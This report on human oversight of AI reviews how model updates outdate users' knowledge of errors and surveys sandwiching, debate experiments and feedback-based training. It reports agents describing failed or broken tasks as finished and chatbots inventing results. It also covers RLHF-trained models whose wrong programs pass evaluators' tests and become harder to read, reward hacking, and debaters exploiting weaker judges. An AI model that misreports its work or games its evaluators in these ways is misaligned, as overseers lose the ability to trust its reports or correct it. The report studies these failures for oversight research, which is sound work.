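Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. A model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the setting themselves. If people approve actions by hand when the work is risky, as Anthropic recommends for important changes to live systems, we would expect more serious harm in those sessions even if approval helped prevent it.

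Awareness of the risks doesn't seem to make developers more careful. Among developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. Adjusting for how long and how often developers had used agents hardly changed the gap. Developers may know that agents sometimes leak passwords but not know which requests to read closely.

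### Directing an agent without knowing where it fails

Experienced developers have learned some useful ways of working with coding agents. Those whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed split large jobs into small ones, wrote out the requirements, agreed on tests with the agent, and started again when a long session went off course. One described having a sense of what the agent gets wrong and what it nearly always gets right, which helped with planning. This is the closest any of them came to describing an error boundary, but nobody tested whether that sense was accurate. Developers' impressions are weak evidence, because the developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time.

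Most of these methods work even if the developer doesn't know where the agent fails. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right at the first attempt, and the developer's tests catch 16 of the 20 failures. If she sends those 16 back until they pass, she ends up with 96 correct results, whether or not she could have predicted the failures. All 100 sessions end with passing tests, so a model reading the transcripts could count every one as a verified success, including the four that are wrong.

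Knowing where the agent's competence ends would help her find those four. She might know, for example, that this agent often writes code that fails when two users change the same record at once, and that her tests don't cover that case. Her success rate alone gives her no reason to look.

A programmer is least likely to notice errors in subjects that are new to her. Several of the developers interviewed trusted the agent more when they knew less. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month before, after reading every line and finding that it looked legitimate. The feature worked, and the session would probably have counted as a success, even though the developer couldn't have said what mistakes to expect.

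An agent's own account of its work may not correct a programmer who misjudges what it can do. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said that agents often reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken, and those are only the cases they noticed. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) found 450 conversations from 2023 and 2024 in which someone seemed to assume that an earlier chatbot could do something it couldn't, such as open a web page or run a program. The chatbot explicitly refused in only a minority of them. Sometimes it made up a result, which gave the user no reason to change her mental model, however many times she asked. Today's agents can open web pages and run programs, so these particular misunderstandings are mostly out of date.

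Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test code and compare versions before releasing it. A lawyer whose agent drafts contracts has no tests to run, so she has to know where the drafts tend to go wrong or read all of them closely.

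## Successive language models: how much of a user's knowledge survives a release

A lawyer who reads enough of an AI's contract drafts will learn where they tend to go wrong. When the developer replaces the model, that knowledge can become outdated in several ways at once. The new model may handle clauses that she learned to write herself because the old one got them wrong, so she keeps doing work she could hand over. It may also get clauses wrong that the old one got right, so she trusts it where she shouldn't. And its mistakes may be rarer but harder to spot, so she catches a smaller share of them.

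### Abilities that users don't know about

OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often coding agents finish tasks from its researchers without human help. EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), gives these success rates:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

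Success rates also varied by kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

Changes this large can reverse a sensible rule about what to delegate. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and she needs an hour to brief an agent and check what it produces. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating saves her an average of

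3p − 1 hours,

which is positive when p is above one in three. At the March rate she would lose about 19 minutes per task by delegating, and at the October rate she would gain about 23. If she decided in March to do such tasks herself and never reconsidered, she was wasting time by the autumn.

She might not find out for a long while, because she doesn't learn whether the agent could have done a task when she does it herself. In the factory game, players saw Marvin's recommendation even when they computed the label, so they could notice improvements without extra effort. The researcher has to spend an hour on an attempt she expects to fail. She could try three such tasks after each release, but three trials are weak evidence. All three would fail 46% of the time at the March rate and 16% of the time at the October rate.

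OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the figures don't isolate improvements in the models. In an extreme example, if researchers had delegated only serving code in March, and 39% of their October tasks had been monitoring, average success would have risen from 25% to 46% without any change in the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) suggests that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. Better choices would mean that researchers had learned something about where the agents succeed, but a single success rate can't separate their learning from the models' progress.

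People outside OpenAI are also giving agents longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work. In 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. But the number of active users also grew more than fivefold in half a year, so many of them were new and had no existing mental model of the agent to revise. The agent also may not have completed the long tasks that users submitted.

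Gains can seem sudden even when the model has improved only a little. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in January that models from late 2025 were incrementally better but had crossed an "invisible capability line", beyond which they could handle much harder coding problems. One possible reason is that small improvements at each step compound over a long job. If an agent gets each step right with probability q, and any mistake ruins the job, it completes k steps with probability qᵏ. Raising q from 0.95 to 0.99 increases success on a five-step job from 77% to 95%, and on a 50-step job from 8% to about 60%. Real agents repair some of their own mistakes, so the actual gain may be smaller. Even so, someone who tried the new model only on short jobs would underestimate how much had changed.

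### Correct answers that disappear

Updates can also remove abilities that users rely on. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) measured this in relevance judging, where a model grades from 0 to 3 how well a passage of text answers a search query. The researchers kept the instructions fixed and changed only the model. They counted a grade as right only if it exactly matched the one human assessors had already given.

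Their figures imply roughly the following for every 100 grades in two of the updates. The first column doesn't add up to 100 because of rounding:

| | Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 48 | 30 |
| Right only before (regressions) | 6 | 28 |
| Right only after | 11 | 7 |
| Wrong both times | 36 | 35 |
| Compatibility score | 0.89 | 0.52 |

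The Gemini update produced, on average, about five more correct grades in every 100. That average doesn't show that 5.7% of grades went from right to wrong, about one in nine of those the old model got right. Yu and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of the old model's correct grades, but the totals add up only if they are shares of all grades. If GPT-4o Mini had lost 28% of its correct grades, the number of correct grades would have fallen by about 16 in every 100, but it fell by 21.

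After the GPT update, average performance got much worse. On one of the two sets of passages, exact agreement with the human assessors fell from 55.8% to 35.6%. But when different instructions had the model rate how well a passage answered each of several questions, and those ratings were then turned into a grade, the update raised exact agreement on the same passages from 39.0% to 45.1%, although 11.5% of grades across both sets still regressed. A user's knowledge of a model's errors therefore depends on how she uses it, and a colleague with a different prompt may find that the same release helped.

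Some updates were much gentler. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% of grades regressed under the simpler instructions.

Relevance is partly a matter of opinion, so these rates may not apply to tasks with clear right answers. A new model that gives a borderline passage a 2 instead of a 3 counts as having regressed, even if another human assessor would have agreed with it. Some of the changes may also be noise. When Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash model three times, its average hardly changed, but individual grades can rise and fall without moving the average.

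The researchers also had a model compare the reasoning behind old and new grades in thousands of Gemini Flash regressions. Under the simpler instructions, the regressions most often happened because the newer model gave too much weight to one detail (31%). With the list of questions, they most often happened because it applied too strict a standard (33%). In another 18% of the cases with the list, the newer model reasoned soundly but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning, so a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed the mistake.

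#### Judges tested on an older model

Regressions in grading also matter because developers use AI judges to score the output of other AI systems when there is too much for people to read. Before relying on a judge, a careful company compares the judge's grades with human ones. The company learns how far to trust the judge, but only for the model it tested. It may be able to replace that model by changing one setting, and nothing forces it to repeat the comparison.

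Suppose a company uses an AI judge to score its search engine every week. If it updates the judge and the scores fall, the search engine may be no worse than before. If it updates both in the same week, it can't tell from the scores alone which update changed them. Yu and colleagues conclude that developers must check a judge against human grades each time they update the model behind it. This needn't be expensive, because once people have graded a set of passages, the company can reuse their grades to check every new judge.

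Automated overseers that keep notes on past work may also rely on notes that are out of date. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents simple jobs, such as scheduling a meeting, then changed a detail of the software without telling them. In one case, they renamed the calendar's "attendees" field to "guests". An agent that had scheduled an earlier meeting used the old name, even though its current instructions listed the new one. The calendar accepted the request and saved a meeting with no participants.

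In tests where the documentation didn't explain what a setting meant, agents with up-to-date experience always succeeded, agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time, and agents with out-of-date experience succeeded 23% of the time. Even when the documentation was complete, agents with out-of-date experience failed most tasks, and they reported 347 of 348 failures as finished work. Announcing the update barely helped. Having the agent check the result afterwards helped, but it more than doubled the number of model calls.

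The experiment changed the agents' tools but not the models, and the software gave no error messages that might have alerted the agents. It doesn't show that people behave the same way, but it is a reason not to let an automated overseer reuse its notes about one model on the next without checking them.

### Errors that become harder to see

In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, the company revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. A reader has to follow the argument to find such an error, because a wrong sign looks much like a right one. Somebody found this one quickly, but a published proof probably gets more careful readers than a draft contract.

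A new model can make fewer errors than the old one while its overseer misses more of them. Suppose an old model makes 100 errors in 1,000 drafts, and a lawyer catches 80. The new model makes 50 in the same number of drafts, but they are subtler and she catches 20. To her, errors seem to have fallen by three-quarters, when they have only halved. She now misses 30 errors instead of 20, even though she reads as carefully as before.

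Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who test AI models professionally at METR, warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities they test are also getting harder to measure.

### What users do after a release

People quickly form habits with a chatbot, but a new model seems to loosen them. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed about 140,000 chat sessions by 7,955 people between April 2023 and May 2024. They separated what people asked for from how they asked, including phrases such as "please" and "can you". New kinds of request appeared at a steady rate, but new ways of phrasing them soon became rare. After 20 sessions, a typical regular user had made about 14 kinds of request but had used only three or four kinds of phrasing, most of them first used in the first five sessions.

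The service offered GPT-3.5 throughout and added GPT-4 in October 2023. Zhu and colleagues studied 246 people who used both. These users' last few requests to GPT-3.5 were worded similarly, but their first few to GPT-4 differed from those about as much as a new user's early requests differ from one another. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as users exploring again.

Some of that difference might have appeared without a new model. The researchers compared people's last GPT-3.5 sessions with each other, then with the GPT-4 sessions that followed, and their wording has more time to drift between sessions that are further apart. These people had also knowingly chosen to try GPT-4, whereas many products change the model without changing the name. Most importantly for oversight, the logs record how people worded their requests, and someone could change their phrasing but still trust GPT-4 on the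 same questions as before.

Users notice some releases. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied 668,000 Reddit posts about AI systems. After OpenAI released GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5. People complained that their writing and coding routines had stopped working, that the model behaved inconsistently, and that OpenAI had taken away GPT-4o, which some of them thought of as a companion. Many of these complaints died down after GPT-5.1. After Anthropic released Claude 4, the share of negative posts fell by 10.5 points as people discussed using it for coding.

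We would expect people who had learned how an older model behaved to complain about broken routines when they met regressions in a new one. But such posts are a poor measure of what a model gets wrong. The sharpest rise in negative posts followed the release of DeepSeek's R1, largely because so many people tried it at once that they ran into errors and downtime. Praise is no better as evidence, since people can be delighted with a model without knowing where it fails.

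### Learning time and release intervals

After an update, the lawyer has to decide how many drafts to check before trusting the new model. Say she wants to be confident that no more than 1% of them contain an error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen drafts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

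For a bound of 1%, she needs about 300 drafts without a single error. At 25 drafts a week, that takes 12 weeks.

Whether 12 weeks is a long time depends on how often the model changes. Rahimzadeh and colleagues put the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two of OpenAI's flagship models, at roughly 14 months. By contrast, Google released four versions of Gemini Flash, from 3.5 to 3.8, within three and a half months in 2026, according to Yu and colleagues. That is an average of about five weeks between versions. These are the results if the lawyer finds no errors:

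| | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | Gemini 3.5 to 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Time between releases | About 61 weeks | About 5 weeks |
| Drafts she can check in that time | 1,525 | 125 |
| Upper bound on the error rate by the next release | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Time left after checking 300 drafts | 49 weeks | None |

On the slower schedule, she spends a fifth of the model's life learning to trust it. The next version arrives on the faster schedule before she has checked half the drafts she needs. She would have to check 120 a week to finish halfway through a five-week interval.

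The 12-week estimate is also optimistic. If the model's true error rate is 0.5%, half the maximum she accepts, she has only a 22% chance of reading 300 drafts without finding an error. If she finds one, she needs to read about 474 drafts in total, which takes 19 weeks. The calculation also assumes that she recognises every error she reads. If she notices only 40% of them, as in the example with the subtler model, she needs 750 drafts, which takes 30 weeks.

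Even then, she would know only the average across all kinds of contract. To establish the same bound for each of five kinds, she would need 1,500 drafts. That would take 60 weeks, almost as long as the time between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

She can shorten the wait by pooling results with colleagues. Ten lawyers who each check 25 drafts a week would reach 300 in just over a week. She may also be able to keep using the old model for a while, since developers often go on selling older versions at a discount. She would keep what she knows but give up the improvements. If she updates and later switches back to the old model, that change would bring regressions of its own. Yu and colleagues found that moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, two versions of a Meta model, turned 6.7% of grades from right to wrong, while going back turned 21.8% from right to wrong.

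### How much of the old knowledge still holds

Nobody seems to have directly measured how fast overseers' knowledge of a language model's errors goes out of date. The factory game, which updated its AI halfway through, comes closest, but that AI, Marvin, was far simpler than a language model. The chat logs and Reddit posts come from people using real language models, but they don't record what those people believed about the models' errors.

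Regression rates allow a rough estimate, because an update rarely makes everything a user knew worthless. Suppose the lawyer has established that the old model is wrong on at most a share e of the drafts she trusts, and the update has a compatibility score of C. If regressions are equally likely on all the drafts the old model got right, the new model's error rate on the ones she trusts is at most

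e + (1 − e)(1 − C).

If e is 1%, the bound would be about 6% after an update like the one from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, which has a compatibility score of about 0.95. It would be 12% after the Flash Lite update and 49% after the GPT Mini update. So even after a mild update, the drafts she trusts could contain several times as many errors as she thinks.

These figures come from grading search results, and stability may be higher or lower for contracts. Regressions may be rarer on the drafts she trusts, if those are the easy ones, or more common, as they were for the doctor with the readmission model.

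If she has kept the 300 contracts she worked on before the update, she can test the new model more directly by having it redraft them, which would take far less than 12 weeks. She still has to read the results, but software can mark what has changed since the versions she approved, so she can concentrate on those passages. If she finds no errors and the old contracts resemble her current work, her 1% bound applies to the new model too.

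This would work less well for tasks she has only just begun to delegate. Her old cases cover only what she trusted the previous model to do, so she has to start from zero on anything else.

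## Human judges in experiments on scalable oversight

The lawyer can recognise a bad clause if she reads closely enough, but scalable oversight methods are also meant for people who cannot judge an AI's work even with careful reading. To test these methods, researchers need questions that the overseer cannot answer but someone else can.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a type of experiment called sandwiching, so named because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Non-experts, who know less than the model, try to get reliable answers from it without help from experts. When the non-experts are satisfied, experts mark the answers. If the results are poor, the researchers change the method and try again. They hope to find a method that works first time, since one day there may be no experts able to mark the answers.

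*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first test, which used published answers in place of experts. Non-experts simply chatted with an Anthropic model that is now long out of date. One group answered exam questions on specialist subjects, while the other answered questions about a story of some 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question.

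| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model did alone. But each group had only four people, because Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each who had beaten the model without help and so didn't count as a non-expert.

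Participants saw the right answer after each question, and their notes suggest they learned something about where the model failed. They came to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. One noticed that it could do calculus despite being weak at arithmetic. Yet their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the questions. With 50 questions in each half, a modest improvement would have been hard to detect.

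The participants may not have needed to know where the model failed. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people were less likely to answer an exam question correctly if they had exchanged more than one message with the model about it. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest.

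A rough calculation shows that this could explain the whole gain on the exam questions. Someone who knows a share k of the answers, and guesses the rest from four options, scores

k + (1 − k)/4.

For the unaided score of 57%, k is about 0.43. The model was right 57% of the time when asked directly, so copying it on the other questions would give

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.755.

Participants actually scored 75.4%. For the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, but participants scored 77%. On those questions, they could ask the model for quotes and look them up in the story, which may explain the difference.

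This strategy requires people to know the limits of their own knowledge, but not the model's. It becomes less useful as models improve, because there are fewer questions on which people know better than the model.

### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018, assuming that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a judge could find the truth without being able to work it out herself.

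Two experiments tested debate using the same collection of stories. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotes that software had verified. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used both people and GPT-4 as debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo.

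| Debaters and advisers | Judges' accuracy with a debate | Judges' accuracy with one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% |

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Debate brought judges' accuracy close to the 89% or more that the researchers expected from people who could read the story.

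Debate helped mainly because the opponent could produce evidence that a single adviser would hide. An adviser arguing for the wrong answer can leave out the passage that disproves it, and the judge doesn't know what to ask for. Khan and colleagues found that failure to get this evidence contributed to 74% of judges' mistakes with a single adviser.

It is less clear whether judges improved with practice. Michael and colleagues told their judges the right answer after every debate, to help them adjust their approach. Khan and colleagues gave no feedback after the initial training, and their judges' accuracy in debates stayed between 86% and 92% over several rounds, with no sign of steady improvement. But they also changed the questions, debaters and instructions between rounds, which could have hidden some learning.

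Practice might still correct some of the judges' bad habits. In a third of the judges' mistakes in Michael and colleagues' human debates, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or immediately after changing her mind. In 38% of the mistakes, she missed a clear argument from the debater who was right.

### Recent experiments with human judges

The newest large experiment used much stronger debaters and gave judges no verified quotes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The 507 participants each chose between two statements, saw a debate or questioned an adviser, and then chose again. About half started with a false belief about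 the general topic.

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, with groups voting by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate probably helped modestly, but the gain in the first row may overstate its effect. Those judges started below 50%, so they would probably have improved even if they had ignored the debate and guessed again. In another group, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate, but this gain was not statistically significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The voting result pools judgements that these same people had already made, so it is not separate evidence that debate works.

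Khan and colleagues had anticipated why judges might do worse here than with the stories, warning that if judges could not verify evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent an account in which that answer was right. Accuracy fell when they removed the quotes in a test with AI judges. Training may also matter, since Khan and colleagues' judges had practised and passed a selection process, while each of Carro and colleagues' judges saw one debate.

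High confidence was also a weaker sign that a judge was right in the newer debates, where 74% of judgements made with at least 75% confidence were correct, compared with 94% in the story debates. An organisation that used confidence to decide which judgements to accept would need a separate threshold for each kind of debate.

A single persuasive adviser can also talk people out of correct beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19. When an adviser disagreed with a judge's initial view, judges' accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Both groups judged more accurately with debate than with a single adviser, and debate helped the mainstream group more.

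#### When the AI is usually right

In most of these experiments, each side was right half the time, so a judge gained nothing by deferring. Real overseers usually have good reason to think the AI is right. Recchia and colleagues therefore told 192 people that GPT-4 was correct most of the time, and gave them questions, 75% of which it had answered correctly. Reading arguments for both answers before chatting with GPT-4 helped people when it was wrong but did not make them more accurate overall. In a second experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

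A good judge can even make a very good AI worse. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 two-choice questions and gets 950 right, and a judge assesses right and wrong answers with 88% accuracy:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 950 right answers | 836 | 114 |
| 50 wrong answers | 6 | 44 |

If she switches to the other option whenever she rejects an answer, she gets 880 right, 70 fewer than if she had accepted everything. But if she sends the 158 rejected answers to an expert who settles them correctly, only six errors remain. In this example, debate works better for deciding which answers to check than for overruling the AI.

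### Training a model to satisfy its evaluators

The judges' decisions in these experiments had no effect on the AI, whereas in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human judgments are used to train it. People rate a model's outputs, and the developer builds a second model that predicts the ratings, then trains the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If the raters accept certain kinds of wrong answer, training rewards those answers too.

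In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects evaluators by having people assess two small models before and after the training. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a story, which they could consult, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. For the story questions, Wen and colleagues tried training with two sets of human ratings, one of answers to similar questions and one of general chatbot replies. For the programs, they had noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they approximated human approval by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests available.

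| Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story answers, trained on ratings of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Story answers, trained on general ratings | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 30% | 48% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort.

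#### How errors move out of sight

Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training they could pass every test the evaluator wrote. They were also harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Training can do this because an evaluator approves two kinds of output, those that are right and those that are wrong in ways she misses:

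approved = right + wrong but missed.

Raising either number raises approval. These invented figures for 100 programs resemble the result above, and assume that the evaluator approves every correct program:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong, and she notices | 56 | 42 |
| Wrong, and she misses it | 24 | 38 |
| Approved | 44 | 58 |

A developer who measured progress by approval would see a 14-point improvement in a model that was wrong just as often as before.

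A model's error boundary can therefore depend on who oversees its training. If evaluators test programs only with small numbers, training removes the errors those tests reveal and leaves those that appear only with large numbers. Evaluators with other habits would leave other errors. In the factory game, an update could by chance put Marvin's errors where a player trusted him. Training on approval tends to put errors where evaluators trust the model, because it doesn't penalize errors that nobody notices.

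An overseer who checks programs the same way the original evaluators did will have trouble learning where the system's competence ends, because training has made the mistakes she would notice rarer. Someone who tests programs differently may find errors much faster.

RLHF doesn't have to have this effect. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being right, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. The effect came from the gap between what was right and what was rewarded. Their models were small and are now old, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

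Training with debate may narrow the gap, since an opponent can point out errors that the judge would miss. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which debate training reduced reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task properly) compared with standard training on AI feedback. They also cite work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the weaker AI model judging them.

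### Interpreting feedback through the evaluator's beliefs

Developers could also try to correct for what evaluators overlook. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating a rating as a response to what the evaluator believes the AI did. In its example, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and evaluators watching on video sometimes gave it credit when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew that the evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball could correctly infer from their approval that they wanted it to grasp the ball.

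In Lang and Forré's theory, an output has features, such as being valid code or containing a security hole, and the evaluator likes or dislikes each by some amount. Let λ be the strength of a feature in the output, ε the strength that she believes it has, and R how much she values it. Then

true value = Σ λR, but her rating = Σ εR,

where each sum runs over all the features.

Suppose she gives valid code 2 points and takes off 3 for a security hole. This simplified version of one of Lang and Forré's examples has three valid programs:

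| | Security hole? | Does she notice? | Her rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | No | – | 2 | 2 |
| Program B | Yes | No | 2 | −1 |
| Program C | Yes | Yes | −1 | −1 |

A developer who knows which programs have holes, but assumes that she noticed them all, has contradictory evidence. Judging by program B, a hole takes off no points, but judging by program C, it takes off 3. The best compromise is to take off 1.5 points, which leaves a valid program with a hole worth 0.5 points. A model trained on these values would learn that insecure code is better than no code.

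If the developer knows that she missed the hole in program B, the contradiction disappears. Her rating of B then shows only that she values valid code at 2 points, and her rating of C shows that she subtracts 3 points for a hole. The developer can work out that B is worth −1, even though she gave it 2.

The method fails without program C. If she never notices security holes, her ratings contain no information about how much she dislikes them, no matter how well the developer understands her beliefs.

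The developer also has to find out what the overseer noticed, which requires a mental model of her errors rather than the AI's. Lang and Forré accept that nobody could specify a person's beliefs exactly. They suggest using large AI models to approximate those beliefs well enough, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested this on real evaluators.

### Knowing when the helper fails

These methods arguably reduce the need to know where an AI fails. Khan and colleagues' judges reached 88% accuracy without having read the stories or studied which kinds of question GPT-4 Turbo got wrong, because the opposing debater looked for the errors for them. If debate worked equally well on harder problems, an overseer would not have to learn the model's weaknesses subject by subject.

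The mistakes that judges still make in debate experiments suggest that an overseer would have to learn to recognize when a debate has failed. In 67% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen its evidence badly. In 26%, it had not properly answered its opponent. A judge who assumes that the better argument is the true one will go wrong in such cases. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their judges' decisions depended on how they expected debaters to behave and how skilled they thought the debaters were.

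AI critics raise the same difficulty, because someone has to know which of their criticisms to believe, just as someone has to know what an automated check on a coding agent's actions lets through. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that these critics help people find flaws in summaries and code, but sometimes invent problems. It also cites a comparison of four oversight games, including debate. In every game, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

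On this evidence, judges who have a helper still need to know where competence ends, but mainly the helper's competence. This could still be an improvement, because a model's errors in contract law may have little in common with its errors in medicine, while an unanswered objection or a claim without checkable evidence looks much the same in both. A judge might learn to spot these signs in debates on questions with known answers, then look for them in debates where nobody knows the answer.

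Researchers have seldom tested whether such learning carries over. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that existing studies mostly measure how well people judge claims while they have help, not how they handle new claims later. Judges who never find out whether they were right may learn very little, as happened with the assistant that was always wrong.

What judges learn about one debater may also mislead them about the next. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges with GPT-4 as their only adviser were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Perhaps this was because GPT-4 lied clumsily. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judges 40% of the time. A judge who had learned to recognise GPT-4's lies might easily mistake a more skilful liar for an honest adviser.

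## Staffing an oversight team

An organisation that already uses AI has to choose overseers without waiting for better research. Some of the guidance on staffing is based on measurements of people working with AI, and some is inferred from measurements of other work or from arithmetic. The rest is untested.

### What the law requires

EU law will soon govern some of these decisions. Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that analyse CVs or assess loan applications. The current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". Overseers must also be able to detect unexpected performance, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system,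 override its output and stop it.

Article 14 mainly concerns how the provider designs and supplies the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers, the organisations that use the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 (Euronews, 2025), and the delay became law in July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes that law as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products covered by Annex I, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

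A briefing with only an average accuracy figure would do little to help overseers detect unexpected performance. Article 14 doesn't specify a test of overseers' understanding or mention retraining after an update, so employers have to decide how to handle both.

### Whom to select

The best-supported advice is to choose overseers by testing their skill at the task instead of relying on job titles. Radiologists who read X-rays more accurately without AI were also more accurate with it, but experience and specialism did not predict who would benefit from it. These measurements cover only one AI system.

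Overseers may not need to be leading experts. Anthropic found that across all the coding sessions it studied, most of the gain in success came from having a working knowledge of the subject. Among sessions that ran into trouble, however, verified success rose from 4% for people rated as novices to 15% for those rated as experts. An employer short of specialists could probably give much of the work to competent generalists, but this inference rests on transcripts that a model graded for success, not for how many errors people caught.

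A more direct test would give candidates real AI outputs that the employer has already checked. If 30 contain an error, 30 don't, and each takes 20 minutes to review, the test takes 20 hours. A candidate who catches 24 of the 30 errors probably has a true catch rate between about 63% and 90%. That is precise enough to screen out weak candidates but not to rank good ones. The employer must also count how many sound outputs each candidate rejects, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error.

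Nobody has tested whether people who quickly learn one model's error boundary also learn the next one's quickly. For an employer whose AI changes every few weeks, how quickly an overseer learns each new model may matter more than how well she knows the current one.

### How airlines requalify pilots

Airlines have long had to decide what pilots must relearn when their equipment changes. In the United States, anyone who commands a large or jet-powered aeroplane needs a type rating. *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, defines this as a permanent endorsement showing that the pilot has completed the training and testing for that type.

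A pilot's type rating is permanent, but she must keep proving that she can use it. *§ 121.441*, a federal rule reproduced by LegalFix, requires an airline captain to have completed a proficiency check in the aircraft type within the previous 12 months, plus another check or a simulator course within the previous six. *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, in the continuously updated online eCFR, also requires three takeoffs and landings in the type within the previous 90 days.

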